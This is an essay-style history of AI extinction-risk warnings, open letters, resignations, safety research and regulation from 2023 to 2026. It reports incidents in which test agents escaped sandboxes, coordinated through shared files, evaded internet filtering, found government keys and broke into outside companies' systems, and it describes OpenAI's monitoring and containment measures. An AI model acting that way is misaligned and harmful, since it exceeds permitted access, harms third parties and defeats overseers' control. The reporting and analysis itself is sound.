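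During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The signatories also wanted new regulators, oversight of large computing clusters, labels for synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want developers to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

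OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now." They also used the field's old metaphor of seasons, proposing to "enjoy a long AI summer, not rush unprepared into a fall". OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter. Eventually 31,810 people signed, but The Decoder later judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

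For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) e-mailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had signed with much hope that the pause would happen, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory had not read the whole letter.

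People signed the letter because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power. Benjamin Kuipers, who had written about Weizenbaum's book in 1976, thought that the companies had no interest in destroying the world, but that each company did not trust its rivals to stop if it stopped. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would help cautious companies justify their caution.

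The 37 signatories chose to reply, so they may not represent the rest. Even so, their answers are a good reason not to assume that all 31,810 signatories feared extinction.

### Hinton leaves Google

At the start of May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, announced that he had left Google after a decade so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He denied that he had left to criticise Google. "Google has acted very responsibly," he said, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him and repeated that the company was committed to "a responsible approach to AI".

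Few leading researchers had said as directly as Hinton that a job had limited what they could say about AI's dangers. But he was concerned about a company's interests, not research grants, so his case does not support the idea that the AI winters had taught researchers to keep quiet.

Hinton had also changed his mind about when machines would become more intelligent than people, which he had thought was 30 to 50 years away or more. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). Brown sets out his reasons in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Large language models had far fewer connections than a human brain but, in his view, held a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Many identical copies of a model could also run at once and share whatever any one of them learned, while people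 have to teach one another slowly.

Hinton expected that somebody would eventually let such systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a larger goal. Gaining more control helps with almost any goal, so a system might pursue it even if nobody had built it to seek power. A system trained on text that included everything written about manipulation might achieve its goals by persuading people.

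Hinton was much less sure what to do. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", because China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources spent on making AI safe. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to the New York Times that scientists should not expand AI further until they knew whether they could control it. He admitted that he had no simple solution and was not certain one existed.

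### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories wanted the world to make preventing extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, a law or a budget.

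*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people who worked in AI had signed a statement warning of that risk. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader of Meta.

The organisers kept the statement to one sentence because they hoped to open up discussion. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Two months earlier, people had argued about whether six months was the right length for a pause and what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A single sentence gave critics less to dispute, but it also committed signatories to very little, and the three chief executives could sign it and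 go on building larger models.

In a YouGov poll that July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters also agreed with the same sentence. A year later, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did, though a student survey and a national poll are hard to compare.

### Present harms or extinction

The sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work its organisers had cited. Timnit Gebru, who founded the independent AI research institute DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had written a well-known 2021 paper with several colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems.

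Critics of the AI moratorium letter pointed to harms AI was already causing: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They traced the letter to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, and accused it of ignoring people whom AI harms now. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many other experts had pointed out the same connection.

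Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the statement with them, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

Gebru and her colleagues also wanted regulation, but of a different kind. Companies would have to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and the design of their models, and answer for what their products did. Artists, gig workers and others whom AI affects most would have a say. Gebru and her colleagues also feared that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to machines, and wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

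Gebru's group went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate all jobs, and had called for labels on synthetic media, which the group had also proposed. But the signatories did not mention the people who filter disturbing material for AI companies, or artists whose work the companies had used without paying.

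Those who warned of extinction usually replied that society could deal with both immediate risks and extinction. In the press release for the one-sentence statement, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and wanted governments to confront the possibility of extinction too. Hinton went further in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, calling it "more urgent" to stop bad people from misusing AI than to prevent a takeover by machines, although he considered them separate problems.

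These replies show that one person can hold both concerns. They are a weaker answer to the fear that legislators and funders, with limited time and money, will focus mainly on the more dramatic danger.

### Those who think the danger unfounded

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human nature onto them. He said that nobody in 1930, before jet engines existed, could have explained how to make one safe, but engineers later made them very reliable. He expected the same of human-level AI.

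LeCun agreed with Gebru's group on one point, that the warnings could serve the companies' interests. That October he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would hold back open research. But his employer, Meta, gave its models away and had its own commercial reason to oppose strict rules, and neither side's financial motives can settle whether the danger is real.

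McCarthy had made part of the same case in 1972, writing that machines would not want power unless somebody programmed the motive into them. The usual reply is Hinton's point about subgoals, that a machine could seek control as a means to some other end. The comparison with jet engines is weak for a different reason, which is that engineers learned from engine failures and crashes that killed some people, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. LeCun could answer that weaker systems will fail first and give engineers the practice they need.

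Some such failures have now happened. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models exceeded their limits while carrying out a task, so their behaviour is closer to what Hinton described than to a machine that wants to rule. The companies noticed and responded, as LeCun would have predicted, but only after the models had reached real systems.

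### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people is partly testable. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

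Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them. Those who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. If the distraction claim were right, their worry about present harms should have fallen.

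A sample of this size makes it unlikely that the researchers missed a large effect. But they measured something narrower than the critics' complaint. Participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments cannot show what years of repeated warnings would do. Participants could also say they were very worried about both problems without having to choose between them. A stricter test would ask people to divide a fixed sum of money between the two.

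The experiments also studied members of the public rather than ministers or editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. In the news, at least, extinction has not crowded out other concerns. Existential risks appeared in only 7.2 per cent of the articles reporting harm that Allaham and colleagues analysed.

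### From a pause to a prohibition

In 2024 some of the warnings turned to how AI companies treated their own staff. That May, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead research on controlling very capable AI, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, current and former employees of leading AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They named risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that might end in human extinction.

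They asked companies for four commitments, which AI for Less Suffering summarises. Companies should not make staff sign agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Companies should also set up an anonymous way to report concerns, let staff raise them with regulators and the public, and not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. These commitments would have helped employees worried about biased software as much as those worried about extinction.

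The most extreme demand appeared in a book. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause far too little. The book's argument has several steps:

- Engineers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it, so they cannot choose exactly which goals it ends up with.
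- A system that behaves well in training may have goals that only resemble the intended ones, and the difference may appear only when it becomes much more capable.
- A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and people could not defeat it.
- Nobody would get a second attempt after the first serious failure.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concluded that governments should sign a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. An international body would monitor collections of advanced chips above a set size, which could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Countries would have to be willing to use force against a data centre that defied the treaty.

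One can accept the first step and still doubt the second. At a public event, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised with Soares the possibility that large language models, because they learn from human writing, may be better at interpreting human goals than earlier kinds of AI would have been. But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it, so the objection succeeds only if training also gives the system those goals. Researchers cannot yet inspect a model's goals well enough to settle this disagreement about how training works.

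On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, much shorter than its 2023 letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The signatories set no time limit and did not say who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

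The signatories were an unusual group that included Donald Trump's former strategist as well as Hinton and Bengio (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 names, and the total later passed 134,000.

The signatories did not agree on what they had signed. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. The text allows both readings, since it would forbid the work until developers met certain conditions, and people disagree about whether anyone could ever meet them. Hinton signed even though he had called a six-month pause unrealistic in 2023. He may have changed his mind, or, like many who signed the first letter, he may have supported something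 he did not expect to happen.

Tegmark overstated the public's support when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found that 5 per cent favoured the existing unregulated development, but some of the other 95 per cent could have wanted only modest rules or had no opinion. The more relevant figure was the 64 per cent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

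### An evening at Harvard

Kestin questioned Soares at an event on 11 March 2026, one of the few times anyone has measured opinions before and after a warning. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book's argument. Kestin then interviewed him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the results of an anonymous survey that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

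The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the median could move only by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

How much they moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
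|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People with little familiarity and people with a lot had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. Newcomers were probably hearing the argument for the first time, while the others had already taken it into account. The fall among the experts amounts to two people and could easily be chance.

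The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People who had just listened to him might have felt expected to give a higher number. They had also chosen to attend an event about a book with a frightening title, so they may have been unusually open to its argument. No one surveyed them again weeks later. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change interested newcomers' views that evening. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support the narrower finding that warnings increase concern about catastrophe, but neither study shows that the effect lasts.

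### September 2026

By the summer of 2026, many of the people giving warnings still worked for AI companies. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

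The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. By one count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's, including DeepMind. Soares accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi defended the vague wording because it let people who disagreed about the size of the danger all sign.

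On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had also signed, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In posts on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but believed they had to build such AI before less responsible rivals did. He asked other researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than put their heads down.

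Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase their views in the press to "sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Such a gap would be a sign that people were protecting their field or their company. But the evidence is one man's account, and several of these executives had already signed the statement on extinction, so they may have hidden how strongly they felt more than what they believed.

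Two senior colleagues supported him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". All three feared what might follow once AI could improve itself. Axios pointed out that none of them was describing an imminent threat.

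Nolan compared Hubinger's number with the 10 per cent that the typical machine learning researcher gave when asked about extinction through a loss of control. The resemblance is misleading because the researchers' question had no deadline, while Hubinger was talking about ten years, which makes his estimate considerably more alarming. His estimate was a personal judgement, and he did not say how he had reached it. Marks gave no figures for his remark about seniority.

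### Replies and doubts

Some critics suspected that the warnings were a sales technique. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Critics also thought the companies wanted rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. His answer also doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs, though admitting to having no plan for controlling the product seems unlikely to attract investors.

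Coxon's evidence was limited. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared what pressure to race would make it do later. Fortune (2026) criticized him for not explaining what people should do about the danger. The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by the colleagues who agreed with Coxon than by Coxon. Newport remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction failed, which is a reason for caution about short deadlines but doesn't show whether later predictions will fail too.

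Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for every company. Leaders of both companies were thus asking for a way to slow development that they did not think they could use alone. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Hinton had given the same reason in 2023 for thinking a pause was unrealistic.

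By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Bengio's advice contradicts the reasoning that keeps many AI company employees in their jobs. Coxon said Anthropic's staff believe that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that a careful company should do it first. If they are right, departures leave the work to people who care less about safety. But if their presence mainly reassures the public and helps a company compete, they are speeding up the race they fear. Coxon's case offers some support for each side, because he gave up any influence over Anthropic's models by leaving but reached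 far more people than he could have as an employee.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024 (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about 1 million views in two days. Coxon was less senior than Leike or Hinton, and his message was not new.

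Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. In February and March 2026, opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, went from evenly split to mostly opposed. This shift happened largely after Leike wrote and before Coxon did. People who were already angry about electricity prices may have been more willing to believe the worst about AI companies. Sharma's post appeared just as opinion was turning, so its small audience is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

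He also considers what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade may start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right.

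Two other differences probably mattered. Leike and Sharma had written before models at both companies broke into outside systems. By the time Coxon wrote, readers had a concrete event to connect with talk of losing control. Coxon's senior colleagues also confirmed his account within hours, while still working for the company he had criticised. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each cause mattered, because all of them were present at once.

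View counts on X measure attention, and they include people who laughed at a post as well as those it frightened. Politicians noticed quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. But the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was almost the same in September as in March.

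## Has concern changed research, company conduct and law?

Concern about AI now leads to more action than it did in the 1970s, when Donald Michie could not get his group from Villa Serbelloni to meet again. Safety research has grown from almost nothing to about a twelfth of the papers at leading machine learning conferences. OpenAI twice paused part of its training in 2026, and the EU can now fine the developers of general-purpose AI models. But the US Congress has passed none of the three main bills on advanced AI, and incidents did more than any rise in public worry to prompt the steps companies and governments took in 2026.

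### Safety research

The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out the papers on making advanced AI safe.

| Year | Safety's share of papers | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
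| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, but that explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share of conference papers, there would have been about 40 in 2026.

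Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar rise at ten conferences, from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Both counts used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so they could share some errors. Silva also ran a sample through a model from another family, which agreed in 98 per cent of cases on whether a paper belonged in the study.

Safety makes up a much smaller share of AI research as a whole. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a broader definition and found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period but was still about 2 per cent of AI research. This count stops just before the sharpest rise at the conferences, so the share may be higher now. According to ETO's *AI safety*, safety output grew by 66 per cent in the United States and 365 per cent in China between 2019 and 2024, though China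 still published far fewer articles.

Figures for staff and money are much less reliable. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, a partly machine-written reference page, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in early 2026, up from about 400 in 2022, with funding of $150–400 million a year. The wide range shows how uncertain the funding estimate is. Funding is also a poor guide to what researchers are working on. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 lines of research since 2005, finds that funding and researchers' attention rarely move together, and that one often follows the other by years.

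Concern probably explains only part of the growth in papers. Researchers' support for giving safety more priority rose mainly between 2016 and 2022, but the papers multiplied after 2023, once large language models had arrived. In 2014 Stuart Russell thought the main obstacle was that researchers would not know where to start, and models that anyone could test removed much of that difficulty. Companies also needed chatbots that followed instructions and did not embarrass them, so even people who doubted that AI was dangerous had a reason to study how chatbots behaved.

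The people doing the work have changed too. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder devoted to safety, compared with 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the small community that had long worried about the subject.

Much of what they study is only loosely related to catastrophe. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Of 2,182 safety papers, Silva found only 28 whose main topic was biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways to contain them. The three-conference count has 101 papers under the same headings, so the number depends on how a classifier sorts the papers, but both totals are small. Counts of conference papers also miss a lot of work on these subjects, which often appears in company reports, preprints and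 blog posts.

Silva mainly objects that safety research ignores harm to Black people and has overshadowed research on AI ethics, which covers topics such as discrimination and privacy. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. But the number of ethics papers had nearly quadrupled since 2020, and their share of all papers had not fallen. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because mentioning only catastrophic risk did not count. Still, none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities, even though some methods for filtering harmful text treat African American English unfairly.

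### Safety frameworks

Companies began to publish formal safety rules in 2023. That October, OpenAI (2023) described its plans for a Preparedness Framework in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Such a framework lists dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and names the safeguards a company will need if a model reaches one.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits. Twelve had published frameworks by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Because it was unclear what each company had committed to do, the researchers judged the frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from other dangerous industries.

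According to Silva, the frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee. The risks the frameworks cover are much closer to the concerns of people who study catastrophe than to those of the public, who put jobs and privacy first.

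The frameworks were voluntary, but lawmakers have started to build on them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices met California's law on advanced AI and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. A company that drops its framework may therefore have to answer to a regulator as well as its critics.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The frameworks had their hardest test in the summer of 2026. In July, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment while the company was measuring how well they could hack. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately, but they left files for one another on an internal service that stored software components and used the same service to reach the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that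 hosts AI models, and of four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI attributed the pause to the July incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not date the pause, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places it in July, before OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at that level. If that is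 right, the incident was the more likely trigger.

OpenAI then isolated its training systems more strictly and watched them more closely. When monitoring software reported a probable breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as what it was monitoring, an expense that suggests the company wanted more than good publicity.

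The pause did not delay Astra for long, however. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. Ten days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI's largest planned training run had still been on hold in mid-August.

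Another model escaped on 20 September while learning to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, much longer than the rule announced in August seems to allow.

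Condon links the pause that followed to different incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. Agents had found developer keys for Education Department data, and had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI itself attributed the pause to the escape of 20 September. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

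OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. Condon dates the decision to halt the rest to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted less than a week.

The changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI set them out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞 summarises in detail. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind two additional, independent blocks, and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Each model must pass a safety review before staff can use it in their normal work, and another before the public can use it.

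In November, OpenAI also began to host assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration.

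No government ordered either pause, and OpenAI alone decided when to end each one. Sam Altman raised the possibility of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting that September. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still promised future proposals on how the industry could slow down together.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments began addressing the most serious risks within a year of ChatGPT's release. In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test new models.

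The word "safety" then disappeared from the summits' titles. The 2024 meeting was called the AI Seoul Summit, although companies made their safety promises there. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and focused mainly on investment and public benefit. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, focused on economic development and access to AI for poorer countries.

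A change of administration in Washington and competition for investment explain governments' turn away from safety better than a decline in public worry does. About half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI throughout this period.

AI safety returned to diplomacy in the autumn of 2026, outside the summit series. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI's dangers, according to Condon. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham's appeal is not law, and he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

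The same month, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of China's Communist Party, carried an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in *Qiushi* is not binding, but its editors are unlikely to print a view the leadership rejects. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had announced that the country would speed up its AI legislation.

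### Laws in force and laws proposed

The EU has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests. The Commission had not yet used its powers to punish anyone.

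These powers took effect on a timetable that the EU set in 2024, in a law it first proposed in 2021, so the events of 2026 did not produce them. ChatGPT did influence the law, because legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models after its release. In July 2026, the EU postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff.

In the United States, the proposals became tougher within six months. A June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An AI safety campaign group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. In July, both lawmakers were among the backers of the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's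 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill was still meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm others by acting in unintended ways.

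Hashim and colleagues call the change on state laws a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may partly reflect who is writing the bills, since Obernolte sponsored the July version and Trahan proposed the new one. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force |
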